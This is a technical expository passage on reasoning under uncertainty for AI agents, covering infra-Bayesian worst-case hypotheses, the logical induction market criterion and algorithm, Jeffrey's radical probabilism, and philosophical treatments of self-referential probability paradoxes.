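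The Bayesian agent's prior also had to be very wrong for it to choose the high-paying arm in a risky world. Per pull, that arm yields 0.4 more than the low-paying arm in a safe world and an average of 9.6 less in a risky one. A Bayesian that maximizes its immediate expected reward therefore prefers the high-paying arm only if its credence in the risky world is below 0.4/10, or 4%. One that started at 50% would have avoided that arm throughout, because even 100 pulls without a catastrophe would only lower its credence to about 27%. It would have been as safe as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, but also as overcautious in safe ones.

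### How much to leave to the adversary

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, and weights the hypotheses in the ordinary way. This is Kosoy's reply to a common objection to worst-case reasoning, that the worst case is nearly always too absurd to plan around, such as a meteor hitting the house in the next minute.

Suppose the agent can play one of two games, worth 0.6 and 0.5 on an ordinary day. It gives 5% weight to a hypothesis under which a meteor may strike and the worst case is 0 whatever the agent does. The games are then worth 0.57 and 0.475, so the agent still prefers the first. A hypothesis under which the agent's choice makes no difference never affects that choice. But if the agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether the meteor was coming, both games would have a worst case of 0. If saying goodbye to its friends were worth 0.1 with or without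 a meteor, the agent would do that instead of playing either game.

The reply works, but the designer must then decide which uncertainties get weights and which go to the adversary. This decision determined the result in the test with safe and risky worlds. If the designer had put weights on the two kinds of world, the agent would have been an ordinary Bayesian.

More informative hypotheses can make the agent less cautious. If one of its hypotheses describes a steady win rate, the agent can discover that arm 1 wins 70% of the time. It can try the arm occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. Overcaution is then a sign that the agent has too few hypotheses.

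Kosoy uses the worst case because it yields guarantees. If the agent can learn every hypothesis in its class, and the true environment satisfies one of them, then in the long run the agent gets at least the value that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case would give no such guarantee. That is a good reason to use the worst case if a designer cares most about avoiding disasters, but it is no reason to ignore likely gains above the guaranteed value, which the infra-Bayesian agent gave up in nearly every safe world.

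### The prior over partial hypotheses

At least one partial hypothesis is always true, because "anything can happen" is true of every world. But that hypothesis guarantees nothing, so the agent needs hypotheses that are both true and useful. Any version of Solomonoff's mixture that a computer could run converges to the truth only if the whole world is simple and easy to compute. Infra-Bayesianism requires only that the world have some simple, easily computed regularities that the agent can exploit. This assumption is much weaker, and much more likely to hold in a world full of other agents.

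Someone still has to choose the class of hypotheses. The regret bounds for robust bandits hold for every hypothesis in the class, so they need no prior weights, but they apply only to classes with a suitable linear form. For a very broad class, the agent needs weights that favor simpler hypotheses, and these again depend on the choice of universal machine.

The weights can also matter more than they do in Solomonoff's theory. Suppose an agent's regret over a million rounds, averaged over its hypotheses by weight, is 1,000. The regret against any single hypothesis can't be negative here, so for a hypothesis with weight w it is at most 1,000/w. That is 10,000 for a weight of one tenth, but for a hypothesis with a 100-bit program and a weight of 2^(−100) the bound is useless. In Solomonoff's theory, the same weight adds at most 69 to the total loss. Part of the difference comes from acting instead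 of only predicting, since a Bayesian agent's guarantee of bounded loss doesn't extend to its actions either. An agent that has to try things out may also make a mistake it can't undo, and no update rule protects it if its hypotheses disagree about which action is fatal.

Partial hypotheses help an agent that is part of its own world, because its hypotheses can omit the details of itself and of anyone who predicts it. They are less helpful with unproved mathematics. An agent that hasn't worked out whether 2^67 − 1 is prime can leave the answer to the adversary. It will then pay nothing for a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the number is prime, or for one that pays 1 dollar if it isn't. This protects it from a sure loss, but an agent deciding whether to look for a proof would want an estimate of how likely the number is to be prime.

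## Logical induction: prices for unproved statements

Logical induction gives an agent estimates of how likely unproved statements are to be true, which an infra-Bayesian agent lacks if it leaves those statements to the adversary. Logical induction treats the agent's probabilities as market prices for mathematical statements and requires that no fast trading program can make unlimited money from those prices.

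No known method will ever let a computer calculate the 10^100th decimal digit of π. A sensible reasoner who knows of no shortcut would give a credence of about 10% to the claim that this digit is a 7. A coherent Bayesian can't do this, because it must already give the claim a credence of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Conditioning can't help, because it never moves a credence of 0 or 1. The agent can't learn anything by calculating either, because the result of any calculation is a theorem, to which the agent already gives credence 1, and conditioning on something certain changes nothing. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested requiring credences to respect an implication only once somebody has proved it. That allows a credence of 10%, but it doesn't explain why 10% is better than 90%. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, offer an answer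 based on trading.

### Theorems, prices and traders

A deductive process is a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and keeps every sentence from earlier lists. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a program that gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 on each day n. A share in φ is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The prices are the agent's probabilities, and the agent must buy and sell shares at those prices.

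A trader's strategy for each day sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given the prices up to and including that day's. The number of shares must vary continuously with the prices. The trader must also compute its strategy for day n in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

In the betting game, bets paid out every day when Reality announced an outcome. In this market, many shares never pay out, because the axioms may neither prove nor refute the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that is still plausible. A world labels each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence published so far true. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all worlds plausible on those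 days, is bounded below but not above.

For example, suppose a trader buys ten shares in φ at 20 cents and ten in ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. The deductive process then publishes "φ or ψ". In every remaining world at least one of the two is true, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead. This holds even if nobody ever proves φ or ψ separately.

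A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books. An agent that pays 50 cents for a ticket on 2^67 − 1 being prime loses 50 cents, but a single loss doesn't violate the criterion. The agent violates it only if one trader, with limited losses of its own, can keep taking the agent's money forever.

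### A trader at work

Let f be a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input. On day n the market sells shares in "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "f(n) = 2" for 40 cents each. Exactly one of the three is true, so the prices should add up to $1.00, but they total $1.20.

A trader sells one share of each and collects 1.20 dollars. Until the deductive process has run f on that input, all three sentences are true in some plausible worlds. The trader would owe 3 dollars there, so its worst case is a loss of 1.80. After the run, the trader owes 1 dollar in every plausible world and has made 20 cents. It waits until then to sell the next set. After 50 sets it has made 10 dollars without ever risking more than 1.80, and if the mistake continues forever, its profits grow without limit.

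This trader needs a continuous version of its rule. It could sell nothing when the three prices add up to 1.10 or less, a full set when they add up to 1.15 or more, and a proportional fraction in between.

The trader relies only on the inconsistency among the three prices, not on what f computes or which output is right. A similar trader can exploit a price of 60% on both an open conjecture and its negation, a mistake that calibration tests can miss. Exactly one of the two is true in every plausible world, so selling both earns 20 cents immediately, even if the conjecture stays open forever.

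### How the algorithm sets prices

The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The algorithm has four steps.

1. *List the traders.* Go through all pairs of a program and a polynomial. Run the program on day n for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If it produces a valid strategy in time, use it, and otherwise make no trade. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list.
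2. *Cap their losses.* Make a copy of each trader for every budget of b = 1, 2, 3, … dollars. Shrink any trade that could take a copy's losses past b in a plausible world, and stop the copy if it has lost b in one.
3. *Pool them.* Give the kth trader with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b), let it start on day k, and add up the weighted trades.
4. *Find prices at which the pool can't profit.* On day n, search for prices at which the pool's trades gain at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

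To see why step 4 is possible, imagine adjusting a list of prices by raising each one by the number of shares the pool wants to buy, or lowering it by the number it wants to sell, without going above 1 or below 0. This adjustment is continuous because the traders' strategies are. Brouwer's fixed point theorem then guarantees a list of prices that the adjustment leaves alone. At those prices the pool buys a sentence only if it costs a full dollar, and sells one only if the price is zero, so it can't profit in any world. The algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one close enough. (Defensive forecasting uses the same idea for a single price.)

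The pool's gains over all days add up to at most 1 dollar, and its losses never exceed 2 dollars because the weighted budgets add up to 2. If some trader on the list could exploit the market, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and lose at most 2 dollars on the other traders, so its own gains would also be unlimited. This contradicts the 1 dollar limit, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

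A small pool shows how the prices come about. Let p be the price of φ and q the price of "not φ". Ann buys 0.8 − p shares of φ, and Bob buys 0.6 − q shares of "not φ". (They sell when these numbers are negative.) With only these two, the prices would be 0.80 and 0.60. Now add Cal, who buys 1 − p − q shares of each. The pool's trades cancel when

(0.8 − p) + (1 − p − q) = 0 and (0.6 − q) + (1 − p − q) = 0,

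which gives p = 0.67 and q = 0.47. Cal sells 0.13 shares of each and makes about 1.8 cents in every world, at the expense of Ann and Bob. If this went on, at least one of them would run out of budget. If Cal traded ten times as much, the prices would be 0.61 and 0.41, which add up to 1.02.

### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties from the criterion alone, so these properties hold for any logical inductor, not just this algorithm. Each proof assumes that the axioms are consistent and describes a trader that would get rich if the property failed.

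The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy low, sell high and make at least 20 cents per swing while risking only 40. The criterion therefore rules out endless swings like those of the agent that considered a 30% coin and a 70% coin and kept switching between them when the coin was fair.

The limiting prices, written P∞, are coherent. Theorems have probability 1, refutable sentences have probability 0, and the probability that one of two incompatible sentences is true is the sum of their probabilities. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. If the price fell toward 0, for example, a trader could buy one share for at most 50 cents when the price dropped below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it dropped below 1/4, and so on. The trader would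 spend at most 1 dollar in total and own ever more shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world.

If a general claim is true of every number but unprovable, a logical inductor never becomes certain of it, however many instances it checks. This may be unwelcome, but no computable method can be coherent in the limit and also approach certainty in every generalization whose instances are all true.

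#### Patterns before proofs

A program could give every theorem, and nothing else, a probability of 1 in the limit by pricing every sentence at zero and raising its price to 1 when a proof arrived. With a logical inductor, if a polynomial-time program writes down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, the price of φₙ on day n also converges to 1, even if the theorems are extremely hard to prove. If that price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect at least 5 cents and start again.

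For example, suppose a program g always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. Each single case can still be proved by running g, though the running time may grow so fast that the proof for case n appears an astronomical number of days after day n. Once n is large enough, the inductor still prices case n near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to G. H. Hardy, who began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new formulas without proof after checking enough of the earlier ones.

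The same holds for relations between sentences. In the example with the three outputs of f, the sum of the prices on day n must approach 1, though each price may change as the inductor finds evidence about f. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices approaches 3, even while nobody can tell which three are true.

#### Digits of π

A trader can compute the nth digit of π by day n, so the price of "the nth digit is a 7" has to approach 0 or 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use a harder example, the digit at position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function, which outgrows any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Suppose that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no polynomial-time rule can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency, even if it looks at the market prices. Then the price on day n that the nth of these digits is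 a 7 converges to 10%. If it kept dropping to 8%, a trader could profit by buying whenever it did, because about one share in ten would pay a dollar.

This is von Mises's condition on place selections with the time limit that Church's version lacked. The limit allows a credence of 10%, but polynomial time is a convenient choice of limit, not a necessary one. Limiting traders to n² steps would give a less capable inductor that takes less time to run. The result for π also assumes that its distant digits are hard to predict, which nobody has proved.

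#### Calibration

Suppose infinitely many sentences in such a sequence have a price near 80% on their own day, and the deductive process eventually settles all of them. If the fraction that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still returns to about 80% infinitely often.

In the second case, reasonable prices can look badly calibrated. Suppose sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and all the sentences in a group state that the same distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should price each sentence at 50%. But each group, once complete, makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the fraction that are true jumps above 90% or below 10% depending on a single digit. However, if a polynomial-time program can find out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due, the inductor's average error converges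 to zero.

Dawid's Bayesian assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but that probability comes from its own prior. The logical induction theorems don't require any trader to have a correct model of mathematics.

### Comparison with Solomonoff's mixture

A logical inductor can also forecast data. Add symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, each of which stands for a bit that the axioms say nothing about. For a string x of zeros and ones, let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that the bits begin with x. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any universal semimeasure M, such as Solomonoff's mixture, there is a constant C > 0 with

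P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x) for every finite string x.

P∞ dominates M. Suppose P∞ gave some strings far less probability than M does. A trader could spend a dollar on those strings whenever their prices were below, say, a thousandth of M's probabilities. The shares' expected value under M would be at least 1,000 dollars, so they would be worth at least that much for at least one sequence of bits. Traders who wait for larger and larger gaps could together make unlimited gains.

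The dominance is strict. No constant makes the reverse inequality true, because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode a complete, consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, and M gives that set probability zero. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes logical inductors as a computable approximation to a genuine probability distribution that dominates every semimeasure a program can approximate from below.

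The theorem concerns only the limiting prices. A forecaster that used P∞ would have a total logarithmic loss at most ln(1/C) above that of M on any data, but no program computes P∞. A real inductor has to forecast the next bit with its current prices, which the theorem doesn't cover. Because P∞ is uncomputable, it also escapes Putnam's argument, which applies to computable forecasters. Similarly, a program can approach Solomonoff's own forecasts but can't determine how close it is.

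### Guarantees without dates

A logical inductor still satisfies the criterion after changes to its prices on any finite number of days. Every price could be zero for the first billion days, so the criterion implies nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. A sentence about the 10^100th digit of π belongs to many sequences of sentences, and the theorems describe how prices behave far along each sequence.

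No program can compute, for every sentence and every margin, a deadline after which the sentence's price will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. Such a program would let us decide whether any given sentence is provable. We would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin that the price falls outside on some day after the deadline. One search must succeed, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below 1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic.

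The running time is also enormous. The algorithm searches by brute force through lists of prices and checks each list against every way of labeling the traded sentences true or false. With 100 sentences there are 2^100 labelings, or about 10^30, and the numbers of traders and sentences grow each day. Users also can't direct the algorithm to work on one conjecture and ignore the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical and compare it to Solomonoff's theory, which nobody can run but has influenced practical methods for combining forecasts.

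### The prior in the trader weights

The weights 2^(−k−b) are a prior over traders. They depend on the order of the list, which depends on a programming language, so the choice of universal machine returns. The proof shows how much the order can matter. The pool never gains more than 1 dollar and never loses more than 2 on the other traders, so the kth trader with budget b can gain at most

3 × 2^(k+b) dollars.

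The bound is 12 dollars for the first trader with a budget of 1 dollar, and about 8 × 10^30 dollars for the hundredth. If the hundredth trader earns 5 cents each time the prices repeat some mistake, the mistake can recur more than 10^32 times before the prices have to improve. A trader that keeps reinvesting nearly all its money in shares that cost 95 cents and pay a dollar reaches the same bound after about 1,400 purchases, though it has to wait for a proof after each one.

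Changing the order doesn't affect the theorems, but it changes when the prices become good and can permanently change the price of a sentence that the axioms leave open. But the criterion requires such a sentence to have a limiting price of at least a constant times 2^(−κ), where κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. Simpler sentences therefore have a higher guaranteed minimum, as simpler hypotheses do under Solomonoff's prior.

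However, logical induction gives weights to traders, whereas Solomonoff's mixture gives them to hypotheses that must each assign probabilities to all the data. A trader can contribute one small fact, such as that two prices should add up to 1, and ignore everything else. Logical induction doesn't need realizability because no trader has to be right about the world as a whole. Traders resemble infra-Bayesian partial hypotheses in this respect, but the market combines them into a single price for each sentence and doesn't need to plan for the worst case.

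### Changing credences without conditioning

The price of a sentence can change because the inductor has computed for longer, even if it has observed nothing new. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had already defended such changes, for other reasons, in a view he called radical probabilism. He still required credences to be coherent at any one time, but allowed them to change in ways other than conditioning.

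Jeffrey's standard case is a glimpse of a cloth in dim light. Afterwards the observer is 80% confident that the cloth is red, but can't name any proposition that the glimpse made certain and that would explain the 80%. If A is "the cloth is red" and the glimpse raises its credence to c, Jeffrey's rule for any other proposition B is

new P(B) = c × P(B | A) + (1 − c) × P(B | not A).

If the observer thinks that 90% of red cloths and 20% of others are silk, the new credence in silk is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. When c is 1, the rule is ordinary conditioning. Jeffrey didn't think agents had to follow even this rule. Like Vovk's forecaster, an agent is safe from the Dutch book for conditioning if nobody can foresee its changes of mind, so it may change its credences in other ways.

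Demski has used Jeffrey's view to explain logical induction. Someone thinking through a hard problem can't foresee their new credences, because that would mean finishing the thinking. Unpredictable updates are then normal for any reasoner with limited computing power. Demski argues that credences should still converge, since a bookmaker can profit from endless swings, and that they should be calibrated. Conditioning guarantees neither convergence nor calibration if the truth is missing from the prior.

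A Bayesian can answer that the agent with the two biased coins gave a fair coin probability zero, so it was certain the problem would not arise. Or the Bayesian can add the fair coin to the agent's hypotheses. But then a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times and so on will keep the estimated bias swinging between about 1/6 and 5/6, and the Bayesian will have to add another hypothesis. Demski allows that some general prior may handle all such examples, but doesn't claim to know whether Solomonoff's does.

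In the argument for convergence, the bookmaker's profit isn't guaranteed as it is in a Dutch book, because a bookmaker who buys a ticket at 40 cents may wait forever for the price to rise. The argument works only for someone who already accepts the looser standard of logical induction, under which an agent is at fault if a trader with limited losses can make unlimited gains.

Another Bayesian reply is that any change of credence, except one that raises a credence from zero, can count as conditioning on extra evidence if we choose suitable probabilities for that evidence. This is true, but we choose those probabilities to produce the change, so they can't justify it. The algorithm finds the new prices by searching for a fixed point, and the agent has no earlier proposition to condition on. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that this way of updating is not very transparent. Ordinary conditioning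 still works for adding assumptions. If we divide the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ and cap the result at 1, we get a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ.

John Wentworth, another AI alignment researcher, has argued in the opposite direction, starting with an agent that nobody can exploit and arriving at a market. Such an agent may act on one set of credences, but it can also act like a committee that trades only when no member objects. For instance, an agent that buys shares in φ only below 40 cents and sells them only above 70 behaves like a committee of two, one with a credence of 0.4 and the other with 0.7. These are Walley's buying and selling prices, with a market in place of a credal set. But it is easy to describe an agent this way, and doing so doesn't show that the agent contains any traders. A committee of two can also avoid sure losses and still learn nothing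 about π. What a logical inductor learns depends on which traders are in the pool.

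## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A logical inductor is a program, and the sentences it prices include claims about what programs will output. Some of those claims are about its own prices. An agent that can reason about itself in this way can consider the sentence

S: "The probability of this sentence is not greater than 1/2",

where the probability is the agent's own credence. S is true if the agent's credence in it is 1/2 or less, and false otherwise. Philosophers call such a sentence a probabilistic liar, after the liar paradox, "this sentence is false".

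Suppose the agent gives S a credence of 0.3. Then S is true, and an agent that knows its own credence can see this, so it ought to be certain of S. But if its credence is 1, S is false and its credence ought to be 0, which would make S true again.

### Four assumptions

The conflict doesn't require certainty. It follows from four assumptions:

1. *Legitimacy.* S is a meaningful sentence, and the agent gives it the same credence as the equivalent claim "my credence in S is not greater than 1/2".
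2. *One number.* The agent's credence in S is a single number.
3. *Coherence.* The credences in S and "not S" add up to 1.
4. *Self-knowledge.* If the credence in S is greater than 1/2, the agent gives a credence above 1/2 to the claim that it is. If the credence isn't greater than 1/2, the agent gives a credence above 1/2 to the claim that it isn't.

Suppose the agent's credence in S is 1/2 or less. By self-knowledge, the agent gives a credence above 1/2 to "my credence in S is not greater than 1/2". This claim is equivalent to S, so the agent's credence in S is also above 1/2, which contradicts the supposition.

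Now suppose the agent's credence in S is above 1/2. By self-knowledge, the agent gives a credence above 1/2 to "my credence in S is greater than 1/2", which is equivalent to "not S". Coherence then requires a credence in S below 1/2, so this case also ends in contradiction.

An agent can sometimes hold a stable credence in a claim whose truth depends on that credence. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, discusses an example by Hilary Greaves. Alice's insecure boss prefers to promote people who lack confidence, so if her credence in being promoted is x, her chance is 1 − x. A credence of 0.5 matches the chance, so it is stable. But if the boss promotes her exactly when her credence is below 0.5, no credence is stable, because her chance jumps from 1 to 0 at that point. An adversary who reads forecasts uses the same kind of jump to defeat every deterministic forecaster.

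The quickest solution would be to ban sentences like S. One way is to build a hierarchy of languages, each able to describe only the probabilities of sentences in the languages below it. Campbell-Moore (2015), in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, objects that this would also ban ordinary remarks. Suppose a candidate named Smith admits having little confidence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. If Smith wins, the remark turns out to be about itself. A ban would also make it hard to express general claims, such as that Annie is certain Billy is unsure of something. Once a language can express such claims and do arithmetic, a standard construction of Gödel's produces sentences like S.

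### Caie's incoherent credences

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), the philosopher Michael Caie proposed giving up coherence. Giving up self-knowledge instead would mean that rationality sometimes requires an agent to be wrong or unsure about its own mind, which Caie found implausible.

Caie also argued that incoherent credences can be more accurate than coherent ones. His sentence is "my credence in this sentence is not at least 1/2", which differs from S only in being false when the credence is exactly 1/2. Under the quadratic score, a coherent agent minimizes its total penalty for the sentence and its negation by giving each a credence of 0.5, for a total of 0.5. An agent that gives 0.5 to the sentence and 1 to its negation has a total penalty of only 0.25, because the sentence is false.

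By the same calculation, the most accurate credences for S are 0.5 in S and 0 in "not S", since S is true when the agent's credence in it is 0.5. The agent then gives only 0.5 to the true claim that its credence in S is not greater than 1/2, so it has lost the self-knowledge that Caie wanted to keep. Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, finds that judging credences this way can also require negative credences, or different credences in logically equivalent sentences.

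Greaves gives an example that casts doubt on the whole approach of judging beliefs by their accuracy. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten other children can read her mind, and each will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If x is 1, each of the ten has a 50% chance of coming out, and the best she can do is give each a credence of 0.5, for a total penalty of 2.5. If x is 0, she has a penalty of 1 for being wrong about the first child, but all ten others are sure to come out and she can predict this perfectly, so her total penalty is only 1. Her beliefs are therefore more accurate overall if she denies what she plainly sees. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein reply that we should judge a state of belief by how well it fits the world, and ignore what adopting it would cause.

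The Dutch book argument doesn't support coherence here either. If the agent's credence in S is 1/2 or less, a bookmaker can buy a ticket on S from the agent at that price and collect a dollar. If the credence is higher, the bookmaker can sell the agent a worthless ticket at that price. The agent loses at least 50 cents in both cases, whether or not its credences are coherent. Campbell-Moore advises the agent not to bet at its credences in such cases.

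Giving up coherence doesn't solve a related paradox. In *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles*, Schechter starts from the principle that it is rational to give zero credence to any claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". Let L be the sentence "the rational credence in L is 0". By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0. Both conjuncts are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. But this is L, so we have proved L, and it can't be rational to give zero credence to something we have just proved. The argument never adds the credences in a sentence and its negation. Caie was right that the four assumptions conflict, but this paradox makes the case for rejecting coherence less convincing.

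### Campbell-Moore's ranges

Campbell-Moore keeps S in the language and gives up the assumption that it has a single probability. The method adapts Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth. In the simplest case, we start with a set of possible worlds whose weights add up to 1. In each world, we mark every sentence that mentions neither truth nor probability as true or false. We then mark further sentences in rounds, using the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" and two rules for probability:

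- Mark "the probability of A is greater than r" as true once the worlds where A is marked true have a total weight above r.
- Mark it as false once the worlds where A is marked false have a total weight of at least 1 − r.

The process stops at a fixed point, where another round would add no marks. A sentence's probability then ranges from the weight of the worlds where it is marked true to 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is marked false.

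If half the weight is on worlds where a coin lands heads, "the probability of heads is greater than 0.4" is marked true in the first round, and claims about its probability are marked in the next. S is never marked, because marking it true requires worlds with at least half the weight where it is already marked false, and marking it false requires worlds with more than half the weight where it is already marked true. The probability of S therefore ranges from 0 to 1, while that of "S or the coin lands heads" ranges from 1/2 to 1.

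The self-knowledge principle needs rewording. In Campbell-Moore's version, if it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, then the agent is certain that the probability of A is at least r. "True" here applies only to sentences that the process has marked true. Since the process leaves S unmarked, the principle requires nothing about S and no longer leads to a contradiction.

One drawback is that "S or not S" also has a range of 0 to 1, although logic guarantees that it is true. In the 2016 thesis, Campbell-Moore develops a variant that avoids this and closely resembles a credal set. Another drawback is that the finished model doesn't mark S as true. Seen from outside, the model doesn't give S a probability greater than 1/2, since the lower end of its range is 0, and that seems to be all S claims.

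The thesis also describes a revision theory, which keeps classical logic and ordinary probabilities but replaces the single model with an endless series of them. In one version, a sentence's probability at each stage reflects how often it was true at earlier stages. S is true at a stage whenever it was true in at most half of the earlier ones, and its probability approaches 1/2. A drawback is that there is no good reason to treat any one stage as the correct one.

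### Bowen's suspension of judgment

Campbell-Moore's ranges describe a formal language but don't settle what attitude toward S an agent should take. Bowen proposes that the agent suspend judgment.

Suspending judgment is different from having a credence of 1/2. An agent that suspends judgment on three independent claims should probably also suspend judgment on their conjunction. But if it gives each claim a credence of 1/2, it must give the conjunction a credence of only 1/8. Bowen therefore represents suspension by a credal set whose probabilities for the claim range from below 1/2 to above it. For S, the natural range is the whole interval from 0 to 1.

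Every distribution in the set is coherent, so Bowen weakens coherence much less than Caie does. The contradiction disappears because deriving it requires the agent's credence in S to be a single number. An agent with a credal set can examine its own attitude without finding a reason to change it. Bowen suggests that in that case S is neither true nor false.

But we can write a new sentence about the whole set:

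R: "Every distribution in my credal set gives this sentence a probability below 1/2."

If every distribution gives R a low probability, R is true. The agent can see this, so it ought to be confident of R. If at least one distribution doesn't give R a low probability, as when the agent suspends judgment on R, then R is false, and every distribution ought to give it a low probability. Philosophers call this a revenge problem, because the solution to the first paradox can be used to construct another.

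Bowen replies that the agent should have an indeterminate attitude toward R, just as it can be indeterminate whether an orange-red patch is red. We represent this attitude by a set of credal sets. In some of them, every distribution gives R a probability below 1/2, and in others at least one distribution does not. It is indeterminate which credal set is the agent's. Relaxing the self-knowledge requirement is then reasonable, since an agent can't be expected to know what is indeterminate.

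The next revenge sentence is "it is indeterminate whether every distribution in my credal set gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". Bowen answers it with a set of sets of credal sets, and continues in the same way for each further sentence. This works only if it is sometimes indeterminate whether something is determinate, so Bowen has to reject at least one standard principle of modal logic, such as the principle that whatever is determinate is determinately so. If the levels of indeterminacy ended at some point, a stronger revenge sentence could defeat the strategy.

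Bowen's response is more plausible for people than for programs. It may be indeterminate what a person believes about R, but if an agent stores its credal set in memory, the set is whatever is stored there, and the agent could check its memory to find out whether R is true.

### Approximate self-knowledge

The remaining option is to weaken the fourth assumption, self-knowledge. This assumption is demanding because it requires the agent to distinguish a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.5000001.

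Requiring self-knowledge only about certainties can still lead to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that an agent that is certain of something is certain that it is certain. If a coherent agent were certain of the sentence "I am not certain of this sentence", it would also be certain that it was certain, and hence that the sentence was false. So the agent isn't certain of the sentence, which means that the sentence is true. If the agent is certain of everything we can prove in this way, it is certain of the sentence after all, which is a contradiction. The proof relies on the principle itself, so an agent might still satisfy the principle as long as it isn't certain that it does.

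A better approach is to let the agent's knowledge of its own credences be slightly imprecise. Campbell-Moore describes a result by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who require only that if a credence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that it does. A coherent agent can satisfy this requirement. It can't give S a credence of 0.3, because it would then be certain that its credence was between 0.2 and 0.4, and so certain of S. But it can give S a credence of exactly 1/2. It is then certain that its credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and within any narrower limits around 1/2, but unsure whether its credence is greater than 1/2.

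The agent gives probability 1/2 to the claim that its credence in S exceeds 1/2. If that claim is true, the credence must exceed 1/2 by more than 1/n for some whole number n. Yet for each particular n, the agent is certain that it doesn't. Campbell-Moore criticizes the construction for failures of this kind, in which the claim that some number has a property is much more probable than the probabilities of all its instances suggest.

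Logical inductors have blurred self-knowledge too, but they learn it. Let φₙ be a sequence of sentences that a polynomial-time program can write down, and let δₙ be a margin of error that shrinks to zero and that such a program can also compute. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that for bounds a and b:

- if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ;
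- if Pₙ(φₙ) is below a − δₙ or above b + δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") < εₙ.

For example, suppose the bounds are 0.4 and 0.6 and the margin is 0.01. If the price is 0.5, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between the bounds. The theorem guarantees nothing about a price between 0.39 and 0.41.

Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p", for any fraction p between 0 and 1. The paradox-resistance theorem in "Logical Induction" shows that the price of Sₙ on day n converges to p as n grows. With p = 1/2, Sₙ differs from S only when the price is exactly 1/2.

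If the price of Sₙ kept falling to 40 cents, Sₙ would be true on those days, so a trader could buy a share, wait for the deductive process to confirm the price, and gain 60 cents. If the price kept rising to 60 cents, Sₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could gain 60 cents by selling a share. Only prices close to 50 cents prevent such gains.

When the price is near 50 cents, tiny differences in demand decide whether Sₙ is true. Suppose one trader buys 10 × (0.5 − price) shares, so it sells when the price is above 50 cents. If the other traders together want to buy 0.01 shares, the trades cancel at a price of 50.1 cents, and Sₙ is false. If they want to sell 0.01 shares, the trades cancel at 49.9 cents, and Sₙ is true. Traders that respond more sharply to the price push it even closer to 50 cents.

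When p is 0.8, the price must appear to traders to have an 80% chance of being just below 80 cents and a 20% chance of being just above. They would buy if they could detect a higher chance of its being below, and sell if they could detect a lower one. The fraction of true sentences returns to about 80% infinitely often. The process involves no randomness, and anyone who can compute the day's price precisely enough knows whether the sentence is true.

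The guarantee depends on the rule that traders must respond continuously to prices. A trader allowed to switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents could tell from the price whether Sₙ was true and earn about 50 cents a day.

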